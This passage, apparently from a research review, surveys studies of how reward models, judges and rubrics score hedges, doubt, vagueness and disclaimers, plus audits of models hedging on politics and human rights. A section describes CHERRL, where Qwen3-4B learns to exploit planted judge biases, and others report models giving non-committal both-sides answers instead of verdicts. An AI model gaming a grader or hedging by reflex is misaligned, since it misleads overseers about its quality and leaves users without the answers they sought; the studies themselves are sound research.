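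A gap of $d$ between two reward-model scores usually corresponds to a predicted probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$ that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. By this formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings predicts that people would choose the plain one about 99.7% of the time.

Human annotators penalised doubt much less than the reward model did. Zhou and colleagues searched four collections of comparisons used to train the reward model and found expressions of doubt in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Annotators chose answers that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers. The reward model seems to have turned a mild dislike of doubt into a near-absolute rule, though the comparison is loose because the annotators were judging full answers to varied requests.

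The preference may also have affected the models trained with such scores. The GPT-3 versions without human-preference training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version with it expressed certainty more often.

Judge models later showed a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to an answer without changing whether it is correct. In its question-answering part, the judge sees the question, a reference answer and the answer to mark. Llama-3-8B, the smallest open judge, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 47.8% when they expressed doubt. The larger Llama-3-70B accepted 94.8% of the plain answers and 91.8% of those expressing doubt. Such phrases affected all five judges tested, though larger ones less. Human judges marked answers by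 whether they were correct.

This set-up resembles rubric grading because the judge checks one answer against a fixed standard. In the 25-point care rubric, opening the recommendation with "I'm not sure, but" would earn the 5 points for acknowledging uncertainty. It could also make the judge less likely to credit the recommendation, which is worth 10. If the judge behaved like Llama-3-8B, the hedged answer would gain 5 points and lose 4.7 on average, leaving almost no incentive to hedge. If it behaved like Llama-3-70B, the answer would lose only 0.3, for a net gain of 4.7. These rates come from trivia questions, but they suggest that a better judge can increase the reward for exploiting a criterion that only requires acknowledging uncertainty.

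### Doubt and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found what looks like the opposite bias. One of the five features of model-written text they studied was vagueness, which they defined as making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a specific answer about exercise says that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while a vague answer says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being".

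To isolate each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had been rewritten, so side effects of rewriting are less likely to explain a preference for one of them. The vagueness test used 100 questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models and three judge models were compared against the majority verdict.

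The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. Both groups of models chose the vague answer more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so the comparisons used in training may penalize them less. A vague answer could also look more complete because it touches on more topics.

These results are compatible because an answer can express doubt about a specific claim or make a vague claim without expressing doubt. The table shows the four combinations of specificity and doubt for the care question.

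| | No doubt expressed | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Swap the gas hob for an induction one. | I'm not sure, but I would swap the gas hob for an induction one. |
| Vague | There are many ways to make a home safer. | It's hard to know what is best, but there are many ways to make a home safer. |

EMBER and the reward-model test compare answers that differ in whether they express doubt, while the vagueness test compares answers that differ in how specific they are. None of the three studies tested both together. A grader could prefer plain statements to doubtful ones and vague statements to specific ones, and would then favour the bottom-left sentence, which is vague but expresses no doubt.

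The stock answer in the care example mostly avoids admitting doubt. "There is no single right answer" is a confident statement about the question, and "every family is different" is true. The committed answer does admit doubt, in the line "I can't tell from here why she left the gas on". A grader with both biases would therefore mark down the informative hedge and favour much of the boilerplate.

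It isn't certain that any single grader has both biases. GPT-4o was a judge in both the EMBER and vagueness tests, and EMBER found that expressions of doubt influenced it. But the vagueness results are averaged over three judge models, so they don't show how GPT-4o behaved on its own.

### A side effect of training for politeness

How a reward model scores hedges depends on the answers it was trained to prefer. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained reward models to prefer harmful advice on one subject and checked whether the preference spread to others. As a control, they trained the same models on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer was labelled better. The politer answers were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedging words (6.05 per answer against 4.43).

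Puri and Prakash then scored 799 new pairs, each with one harmful and one sound answer. Before the politeness training, the reward model's preference had almost no correlation with which answer hedged more (a rank correlation of 0.07). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.26, so the model tended more to favour the answer with more hedges. It also preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs, up from none. They suggest that hedging may partly explain this, because the harmful answers in the test contained more of it.

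The evidence that hedges caused the change is weak. The preferred answers were also longer and warmer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected answers did. The model could have learned to prefer any of these qualities. Hedging words are also a crude measure. In the only politeness pair the paper prints, the rejected answer is the more cautious one, with "might", "generally" and "it would often be advisable to consult a healthcare provider".

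Still, the result means we can't safely assume that reward models always penalize hedges. In their main experiment, Puri and Prakash tried to avoid this kind of accident by balancing length and hedging between harmful and sound answers. They also told the model writing the sound answers not to default to "see a doctor" when a direct answer was safe, so that a referral wouldn't reveal which answer was which. Developers who collect ordinary comparisons don't have these controls, so if the preferred answers happen to contain more caveats, a reward model can learn to reward caveats even if nobody asked for them.

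### Credit for declining to answer

Written scoring instructions don't always prevent this either. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested whether a document describing how a person thinks helps a model predict that person's behavior. Five judge models compared each prediction with the person's autobiography and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant "refuses or off-base".

Gulaya later audited 192 refusals, identified by phrases such as "I cannot confirm". Their average score was 1.27, and 82.8% scored 1.5 or less, so the judges mostly followed the instructions. But 9.4% scored 2 or more, and 3.1% scored at least 3, the mark for an answer on the right subject with the wrong outcome. Refusals that listed related facts or named the missing information were more likely to get these higher scores. Some may have deserved them, since an informative hedge names what is missing. The five-point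 scale had no separate mark for useful refusals, so the scores don't separate them from the rest.

Longer answers also scored higher when the model had no information about the person beyond its pretraining (a correlation of 0.60). Gulaya attributes the extra length to hedging, loosely related facts and offers to clarify the question. Alternatively, the model may have known more about some people and so written longer and better answers about them. The correlation almost disappeared when the model received facts about the person.

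In a separate check, judges differed widely in how they scored filler. Gulaya gave seven judges a correct answer with generic padding, which should have scored 5. Three Claude models gave it 5.00 on average and GPT-5.4 gave it 4.80, but GPT-4o gave it 3.35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 1.20. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unreliable in general, since it gave only 4.15 to an exact copy of the reference text. Even so, the same padding could go unpenalized in one training run and lower the score sharply in another, depending on the judge.

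The audit is limited because Gulaya works for the company that makes the system being tested, and no humans scored the answers. He argues that the judges' leniency understates the system's benefit, because the extra credit went mostly to answers written without it. The figures on refusals don't depend on that argument.

### Planting a bias in the judge

These tests use fixed answers, so they can't show whether a model in training would discover what a grader likes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind *InfiMed-ORBIT*, built a training environment called CHERRL to study this. One judge model scores the answer against the rubric. A second looks for a single feature chosen by the researchers, and adds a bonus if it finds it:

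$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. The model trains on the biased score, while the researchers also record the clean one. If the biased score keeps rising while the clean score stalls or falls, the model is exploiting the planted bias. The clean score leaves out the bonus but may still be biased, because the first judge is also a language model.

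The researchers planted four biases, one per run, in favour of particular words, a particular layout, blessing phrases and self-praise. None of them is hedging. Blessing phrases are the closest, because a kind wish can be added to an answer to any question, but they don't express doubt or refer anyone to a professional. The form of the reward is more relevant to hedging than the features it favours. CHERRL gives a fixed bonus for including something, as the care rubric does when it awards 0.20 for acknowledging uncertainty. CHERRL's bonus is larger, which probably makes the bias easier to learn.

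Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with each of four planted biases in turn, for a total of eight runs. The model exploited the bias in six of them. It didn't learn to add blessings to instruction-following answers or to use the favoured layout in health answers, perhaps because it rarely produced either one by chance. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for blessings, the score reached only 43.2, and with a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1.

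Models took much longer to start exploiting some biases than others. For the first 60 updates, before any exploitation began, Wang and colleagues divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature a bias favoured by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. In the instruction-following runs, the ratio was 1.09 for favoured words, which the model began exploiting at update 116, 0.86 for layout, which took until update 301, and 0.53 for self-praise, which took until update 478. The three health runs followed the same order, with exploitation starting between updates 68 and 460. One explanation is that a feature of good answers becomes more common as training reinforces those answers, so it is already common by the time the bonus for it starts to matter.

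If that pattern holds for caveats, a model would probably find a hedging bonus early in medical training, where good answers often contain caveats and referrals. Hedges are also easy to write. When asked directly, the untrained Qwen3-4B produced blessings 98.67% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but followed the required layout only 66% of the time. These predictions are based on six runs with other features, and researchers could test them in the same environment by planting a bonus for any expression of doubt.

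### When a rubric and a reward model disagree

Whether training encourages hedging therefore depends on the reward signal. Rubrics can also discourage hedges, as Moonshot says Kimi K2's does, and preference scores for hedged answers can rise, as the politeness experiment suggests. A developer who combines rubrics with preference scores could unintentionally reverse the incentive.

Suppose the reward is the care rubric score plus a reward model's score multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Opening with "I'm not sure" gains 0.20 from the uncertainty criterion. If the reward model penalizes doubt as heavily as the one from OpenAssistant, the same opening loses $5.89\lambda$, so the hedge raises the total reward only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.034. A newer reward model would have a different threshold, but the developer would probably choose $\lambda$ for reasons unrelated to hedging.

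The stock phrases might remain at either setting, because a reward model that penalizes "I'm not sure" may not penalize "every family is different". A lenient judge, like the one in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues that often credited partly met criteria, could still count the second phrase as acknowledging uncertainty. Training on the combined reward could then remove "I can't tell from here why she left the gas on" and keep "every family is different".

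## Audits of released models on moral and political questions

People complain that the models they use reflexively present both sides of an issue. Auditors test those models by asking each one hundreds or thousands of questions and scoring the replies. A count of balanced replies means little unless someone has first decided which questions deserve balance.

### When balance is right

Informed people disagree about assisted dying because they weigh suffering, autonomy and the risk of pressure differently, so setting out the main positions is a good answer to a general question about it. A model also has more reason for restraint than a friend does, because giving the same view of an election in millions of conversations could shift public opinion. Some users ask for a survey of the arguments, and a verdict would not answer their question.

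Giving both sides equal space misinforms the reader when the facts are settled, as with the claim that vaccines cause autism. The same is true of treating a widely recognised right, such as freedom from slavery, as an open question. An accurate survey of views can also be the wrong reply when the user asked for a verdict.

Some questions give a model reasons both to stay balanced and to give a verdict. The daughter deciding about her mother's care wants a verdict on a question where sensible people disagree. The worry about scale is weaker in her case than in an election, because a model that based its advice on each family's circumstances would advise some families to move a parent and others not to. But the worry still applies, because a model that always ranked independence above safety would pass that ranking on to every family that asked.

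### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the verdict

Rubric writers have a good reason to reward how an answer reasons, rather than what it recommends, on questions such as whether a mother should stay at home when her wishes conflict with her safety. A criterion such as "recommends that the mother stay at home" would train its author's values into the model, which would then pass them on to everyone who asked. Under the criterion "weighs the mother's wishes against her safety", either recommendation can earn full marks.

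*MoReBench* (2025) applies this idea to 1,000 moral scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked with care. In others, the AI has to act, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, with at least 20 criteria per scenario, and another expert reviewed each rubric. Criterion weights range from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically detrimental one.

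Of the 23,018 criteria, 39% are about identifying the relevant considerations and 37% about reasoning clearly and logically. Another 16% cover whether the outcome is helpful, and 8% whether the advice is harmful or illegal.

To check that the rubrics didn't favour one side, the researchers had two groups of experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. A judge model then scored both sets of arguments against the rubrics. The sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result suggests that a rubric can reward moral reasoning without rewarding a particular verdict.

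The rubrics give credit for recommendations but don't quite require one. The paper says its criteria cover "giving actionable recommendations", but it defines a helpful outcome as clarifying "the available paths, actions, and their implications". An answer could explain two paths without recommending either. Even if it earned nothing for helpfulness, it could still meet the other five sixths of the criteria.

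Models differed most on this part of the test. GPT-5-mini met 71.1% of the criteria for a helpful outcome and GPT-5 met 67.6%, while Claude Opus 4.1 met 32.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.4%. On these questions, Claude models often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. In one case, Opus 4.1 wrote only that it should provide a balanced analysis covering several ethical frameworks and practical solutions. A Qwen model went straight to possible solutions and their consequences.

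These scores are for thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. For closed models such as Claude, the traces are usually summaries. A model could plan a balanced analysis and then commit to a position in its reply. Scores for traces and final answers correlated at only 0.21 across models, or 0.47 after adjusting for length, so the low scores are weak evidence about what users see.

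A second version of the score shrinks in proportion to the average length of a model's output, which removes much of the reward for listing more considerations. Smaller models, which often wrote longer traces, led in all five model families before this adjustment, but the largest model came first in four of the five after it.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines whether tests like this one are sensitive enough to detect abilities that models already have. The study had models write rubrics for 100 *MoReBench* cases, as the philosophers had done, and a judge checked whether each point in the philosophers' rubrics also appeared in the model's. This measures whether a model can list the relevant considerations. A model could do that perfectly and still write a both-sides answer, because such an answer is mostly a list of those considerations.

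A rubric that scores how a model reasons still reflects its author's values to some extent. The author has to decide which considerations an answer must mention and how many points each is worth, and 72% of the *MoReBench* experts were from the United States or the United Kingdom. Someone who believes certain acts are always forbidden might also object to a criterion that rewards weighing them against other considerations.

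The argument for procedure is a reason not to score which option an answer recommends, but it does not justify giving full marks to an answer without a verdict. A rubric can still score whether the answer recommends an option and whether its reasons support that option. For example, Zhao and colleagues require a report to commit to a clear central position, and any position can meet that requirement.

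### Hedging about human rights

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, looked for hedging on questions they believe models should answer without it. They turned articles 2 to 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 23 questions, such as whether a group should have the right to a fair hearing. They asked seven models each question about the nationalities of UN member states and 11 stateless peoples, including Kurds and Rohingya. This came to just over 200 groups and 4,738 prompts per model.

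Their definition of hedging comes from political science, where it means avoiding commitment by bringing in an opposing view. An answer hedges if it gives an opposing view equal weight, mentions one but plays it down, or alludes to one without elaborating. It doesn't hedge if it mentions the opposing view only to refute it, or if it explains how well a country protects the right in practice. They also recorded non-affirmation, meaning the answer never amounts to a yes. Two judge models had to agree before an answer counted as hedging or non-affirmation.

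The table shows the percentage of groups for which a model hedged, or failed to affirm the right, at least once in 23 questions.

| Model | Hedged at least once | Failed to affirm at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 7.8% | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% |
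| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

These figures overstate how often the models hedged, because a group is counted if it received even one hedged answer. The worst-affected groups received hedged answers to six of the 23 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore hedged between 1% and 7.5% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.1 hedged about 1% at most.

Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged most often but almost always said yes, so its hedges were closer to padding than to evasion. Mistral-7B, a small open model, more often gave no clear yes.

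Hedging also depended on the right in question. No model hedged on slavery or torture. Models hedged most on the right to take part in elections, and property, protest and displacement were also among the most hedged subjects. Adding "Given their history" to the question increased hedging in every model. Because hedging varied by right, it was not purely reflexive. The models seem to hedge more on rights that are more publicly contested, and Javed and colleagues suggest that the models reflect real-world politics instead of human rights law.

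One model answered the same question differently for two groups. Asked whether members of a persecuted minority should have the right to return to their country, it said yes and cited the Universal Declaration. Asked the same about people from another country, it wrote that the matter "involves complex historical, ethical, and political considerations" and listed arguments against, including national security. It had taken the second question to be about an expelled minority whose citizenship the government disputes. There may be a real dispute over who counts as a citizen, but not over whether citizens have the right to return.

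The evidence that hedging depends on the group is weaker than this example suggests. Javed and colleagues found a statistically significant dependence in four of the seven models. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is very strong, but the p-values for the other three are between 0.015 and 0.036. With so few hedged answers spread over 200 groups, the chi-square test isn't reliable enough to make those three results convincing.

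They also conclude that a group's identity matters more than whether it is stateless or how violent its country is. They base this on Cramér's V, a measure of association between 0 and 1, which in this case is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / n}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers. When hedging is unrelated to the group, $\chi^2$ is on average one less than the number of groups, or about 205. With 4,738 answers, chance alone therefore gives a $V$ of about 0.21. The values for hedging and identity run from 0.20 to 0.31, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro's is far above the chance level. Statelessness has just two categories, so its chance level is about 0.015, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's value of 0.08 is well above that. The two sets of values aren't comparable, so the audit doesn't settle which factor matters more.

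### Two developers' political tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both aim for political balance in their models and have published tests of it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics in US politics. The two requests in each pair are on the same topic but come from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies for even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals.

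For even-handedness, the grader decides whether one reply in the pair is better or both are similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Balance within a single reply does not affect the score. A pair can pass with two persuasive essays for opposite sides or with two identical surveys of the arguments.

Of the measures in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, opposing perspectives is closest to ritual hedging. According to the technical notes, the grader checks each reply for counterarguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats, then rates it from 1, a clear, confident argument, to 5, a reply so full of hedging that its position can hardly be made out. Anthropic reports that 46% of Opus 4.1's replies got a 4 or 5, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4.

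Anthropic takes a higher share to mean that a model considers counterarguments more often. But many of the prompts ask for one side, with wording such as "argue that" or "write a persuasive essay". If a user asks for a persuasive essay and can't tell what position it takes, the model has failed. The percentage doesn't distinguish this failure from a fair treatment of an open question, so 46% could be a good or a bad result.

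A model that answered every request with the same survey of views could score 100% on both even-handedness and opposing perspectives. Only the refusal measure could penalize it, if the grader counted the survey as unhelpful non-compliance, but Anthropic tells the grader that caveats alone don't make a reply non-compliant.

The results therefore depend a lot on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded part of the test, it sometimes passed pairs that Claude had graded as failures, in which one reply merely acknowledged that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, also found that judge models often reversed their verdicts on hedging in these political replies when challenged, although the study deliberately used items that judges were likely to find difficult.

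OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five faults:

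- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for one side
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

OpenAI's evaluation rightly penalizes one-sided coverage only when the question is unsettled and the user hasn't asked for one side. But none of the five faults it checks for is needless balance, so a reply that presents both sides of a settled question isn't penalized for doing so. A bare criterion for "multiple perspectives" has the same gap. This could affect the models themselves, since OpenAI says it built the evaluation to help train models as well as test them.

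OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed any sign of political bias. That estimate doesn't measure how many replies were balanced when they should have been decisive.

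Both developers tested their own models with their own graders in October and November 2025, and both have released newer models since. Anthropic says in an update on its election safeguards that it evaluates its models for political impartiality before each launch.

### The same model on different questions

Both Anthropic's test and the human-rights audit included Claude Opus 4.1. On contested US politics, 46% of its replies hedged heavily. On human rights, at most about 1% mentioned an opposing view without refuting it. Javed and colleagues' definition is broader because it includes opposing views that the answer plays down, so applying it to both sets of questions would probably widen the gap. The model's hedging seems to depend on the question.

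The comparison is rough for other reasons. A question about a right is likely to get a yes, while a request for an essay leaves more room for counterarguments. Anthropic also ran its test with Claude's usual standing instructions, which call for balance on politics. And it is easier for a model to treat politics and human rights differently than to separate facts from values within one political topic, for example by answering plainly that human activity is warming the climate and then setting out the arguments over a carbon tax. None of these audits scored matched questions about facts and values on the same topic with a single measure of hedging.

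### Softening a verdict without dropping it

Some hedging may help people accept a verdict they don't like. Psychologists use "conversational receptiveness" to mean language that shows willingness to engage with another person's view while disagreeing with it. It includes hedging, acknowledging the other perspective, emphasising points of agreement and using positive wording. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested its value in moral advice in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*.

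The study used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It selected replies, some by people and some by models, that said the poster was in the wrong. A language model then rewrote each reply to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. In a check on the wider set of human replies, 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. In the main experiment, 200 online participants each compared original and rewritten replies to five posts.

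Participants rated the rewrites of human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. They thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewrite, and would rather take their own problems to its author. The pattern also held among participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain it.

For replies written by models, the gain was only 0.13 points. Those replies were already much more receptive than the human ones, and rewriting added less when the original was more receptive. This suggests that further softening would add little to current models' replies.

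The study doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, because the rewrites changed several features at once. It also measured which replies people said they preferred, not whether they took the advice. It does show that a reply can engage with the other side and still give a clear verdict. The stock answer about the care home contains similar phrases but no verdict.

Isley and colleagues also found that asking a model for receptive language can change its judgment. They described each conflict once from the poster's point of view and once in a neutral third-person account, then recorded how often the model blamed the poster less in the first version. A score of 0.5 means the point of view made no difference. When they told the models to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54, so both began to favour the poster. When the models gave their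 judgment first and then rewrote it in receptive language, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much more receptive.

The study used instructions and did not train any models, but its finding is relevant to rubrics. A criterion that rewards considering the other perspective is meant to reward a style, but training on it might also shift the model's verdict. A separate criterion that rewards keeping to a well-supported verdict might prevent that.

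Isley and colleagues found that common measures of sycophancy rose when replies became more receptive, even though the verdicts stayed the same. The human-rights audit has a similar weakness, because it counts a yes as hedging if the answer also briefly acknowledges a government's objection, even if the acknowledgment makes a sceptical reader more willing to accept the yes.

### Where the balance could come from

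Because these audits compare finished models, they can't show whether rubric criteria produced the balance.

Standing instructions are one possible cause. Anthropic says the instructions Claude receives at the start of each Claude.ai conversation ask for balanced information on political questions and can make a substantial difference. In its comparison, Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 had their developers' instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none, so the instructions may explain some of the differences in scores. They are less likely to explain the hedging on human rights, because Javed and colleagues used the models' programming interfaces, which normally leave out the chat app's instructions.

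Company policy can also shape a model's answers through training. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit a set of written character traits. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects like abortion and gun control without taking sides. These traits work much like procedural criteria, except that they apply to every conversation instead of one question. When Claude gives both sides on abortion, it is probably doing what Anthropic intended rather than repeating a habit it picked up by accident in training.

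Javed and colleagues suggest that hedging may also be a side effect of training that rewards replies many different raters would consider harmless. They didn't test this, and their results give it mixed support. Mistral-7B had much less safety training than the commercial models but hedged for more groups than four of the six did. Its small size may explain this, because a weak model can bring up an opposing view by misunderstanding the question.

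Outsiders could narrow down the causes without a developer's help. They can run a commercial model with and without its published instructions and compare how much it hedges. If the developer of an open model has released a version from each stage of training, outsiders can also see at which stage hedging on settled questions rose.

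## Whether caveats and referrals inform the people who read them

Several studies have checked how well caveats indicate uncertainty in factual, medical and professional answers, and a few experiments have tested how readers respond to the caveats.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form without the detail that identified its subject. For example, they asked which tribe Geronimo led and which tribe "this chief" led. They told the models to answer accurately and concisely and didn't mention doubt, so any hedging was unprompted. Two of the researchers marked the answers, treated requests for clarification as a separate outcome, and recorded phrases such as "I think" or "might" as hedges.

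The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so they were about 2.2 times as likely to hedge when wrong. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, as were 40.2% of the unhedged ones. About 44% of all the answers were wrong, so a hedge should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of error by 20 percentage points, while an unhedged answer should lower it by only 4.

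Sadi and colleagues measure the strength of this signal with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The models scored 0.56, mainly because hedges were rare. In about 70% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, either both answers contained a hedge or neither did.

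On short factual questions, these models had the opposite fault to ritual hedging, since 75.3% of their wrong answers contained no hedge. The problem was worse on incomplete questions. The models asked for clarification on 33.7% of these and guessed at the rest, and 52.0% of the guesses were wrong, compared with 39.1% of the answers to complete questions. Hedging was also less informative on incomplete questions. Wrong answers were hedged only slightly more often than on complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%), while right answers were hedged twice as often (16.4% against 8.2%). Hedges were therefore about 1.7 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, down from about 2.7 times on complete questions. Readers could have used a note about the missing context or the subject the model had assumed, but only 5.7% of the guesses included one.

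The coding of hedges was rough. Plain statements and statements with words such as "likely" went into the same middle category, so some mild hedges counted as unhedged. The two raters also had poor agreement on wording at first, and agreed fully only after they re-read the definitions and scored the wording again.

### Worded confidence and the model's own

A model can hedge honestly and still be a poor guide to its errors if it is confident about things that are false. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, therefore compared models' wording with the models' own confidence. They tested 16 models on 10 collections of questions. For each claim in an answer, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and took the share that agreed with the claim as the model's confidence, $c_n$. A judge model rated how decisive the wording was, $d_n$, from 0 to 1. An answer with $N$ claims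 scores

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |d_n - c_n|$$

Liu and colleagues then averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its wording matches its confidence perfectly at the highest level and not at all at the lowest. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Their answers often sounded almost fully decisive even when their confidence was very low.

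Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, with the best request for each model and collection. Indiscriminate hedging can also raise the score, so the hedges didn't necessarily become informative. By the formula, a model that worded every claim as half certain would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, more than any model in the test. As a better check, Liu and colleagues correlated decisiveness with confidence across collections and prompts, and the correlation was not statistically significant for 14 of the 16 models.

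Tulu 3, one of the small models, is available from three successive stages of training, so the stages can be compared, unlike in audits of finished models. When not asked to express uncertainty, it scored 0.40 for the match between its wording and its confidence after learning from example answers, 0.40 after training on preferences, and 0.38 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The score changed little across these stages, none of which used rubrics.

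A model can learn to write hesitation and self-questioning by imitation, without becoming less sure. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with versions further trained on a large collection of the long reasoning that the DeepSeek-R1 model writes before its answers. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the Llama model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while an estimate of its confidence from its internal activity rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The Qwen model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, and its confidence rose slightly.

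This comes close to demonstrating learned ritual hedging, but the hedging comes from copying examples and concerns the working, not the final answer. How to measure confidence is also unsettled. Across whole pieces of working, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from word probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated by repeated sampling.

### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

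Disclaimers have become rarer in AI models' answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 questions based on patients' internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

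This result does not necessarily contradict the suspicion that training teaches models to disclaim by reflex. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model is not a medical professional and can't replace one. They deliberately excluded phrases such as "I suggest you consult your physician", which most rubric criteria about referral reward. If a model stopped writing "I am not a doctor" and started telling every user to see a doctor, its disclaimer rate in this study would fall.

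The decline in disclaimers is probably real, although the yearly averages make it look neater than it is. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2024 average depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. OpenAI's models alone give a more consistent comparison. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 26.3% of its answers, GPT-4 to 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo to 14.7% and GPT-4.5 to none. The paper's headline figure for medical images, a fall to 1.05% in 2025, doesn't match its results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about 26% of those about mammograms and skin images, which puts the average for the four 2025 models near 10%.

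The lost disclaimers did not always track danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 13.7% on emergencies and 0.3% on medication safety and drug interactions. Disclaimers tracked risk better on images. GPT-4 Turbo added them to 34% of its answers about mammograms overall and to 52% of its answers about mammograms in the most suspicious grade. The decline therefore removed some informative disclaimers along with some that indicated little more than a sensitive topic.

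Other warnings remained common in 2026. Sadi and colleagues also asked their five models 50 safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and found a safety caveat in 90.8% of the answers. The rate was 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician, who would likely know the danger already. But a question about why something is dangerous is hard to answer without a warning. These results can't be compared with the medical figures because the questions and the kinds of caveat differ.

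Together, the two studies are evidence against the idea that every kind of boilerplate accumulates as training methods change. They do not show whether referrals became more common, which the training results from Mahmoud and colleagues would lead us to expect.

### Caveats for an imagined critic

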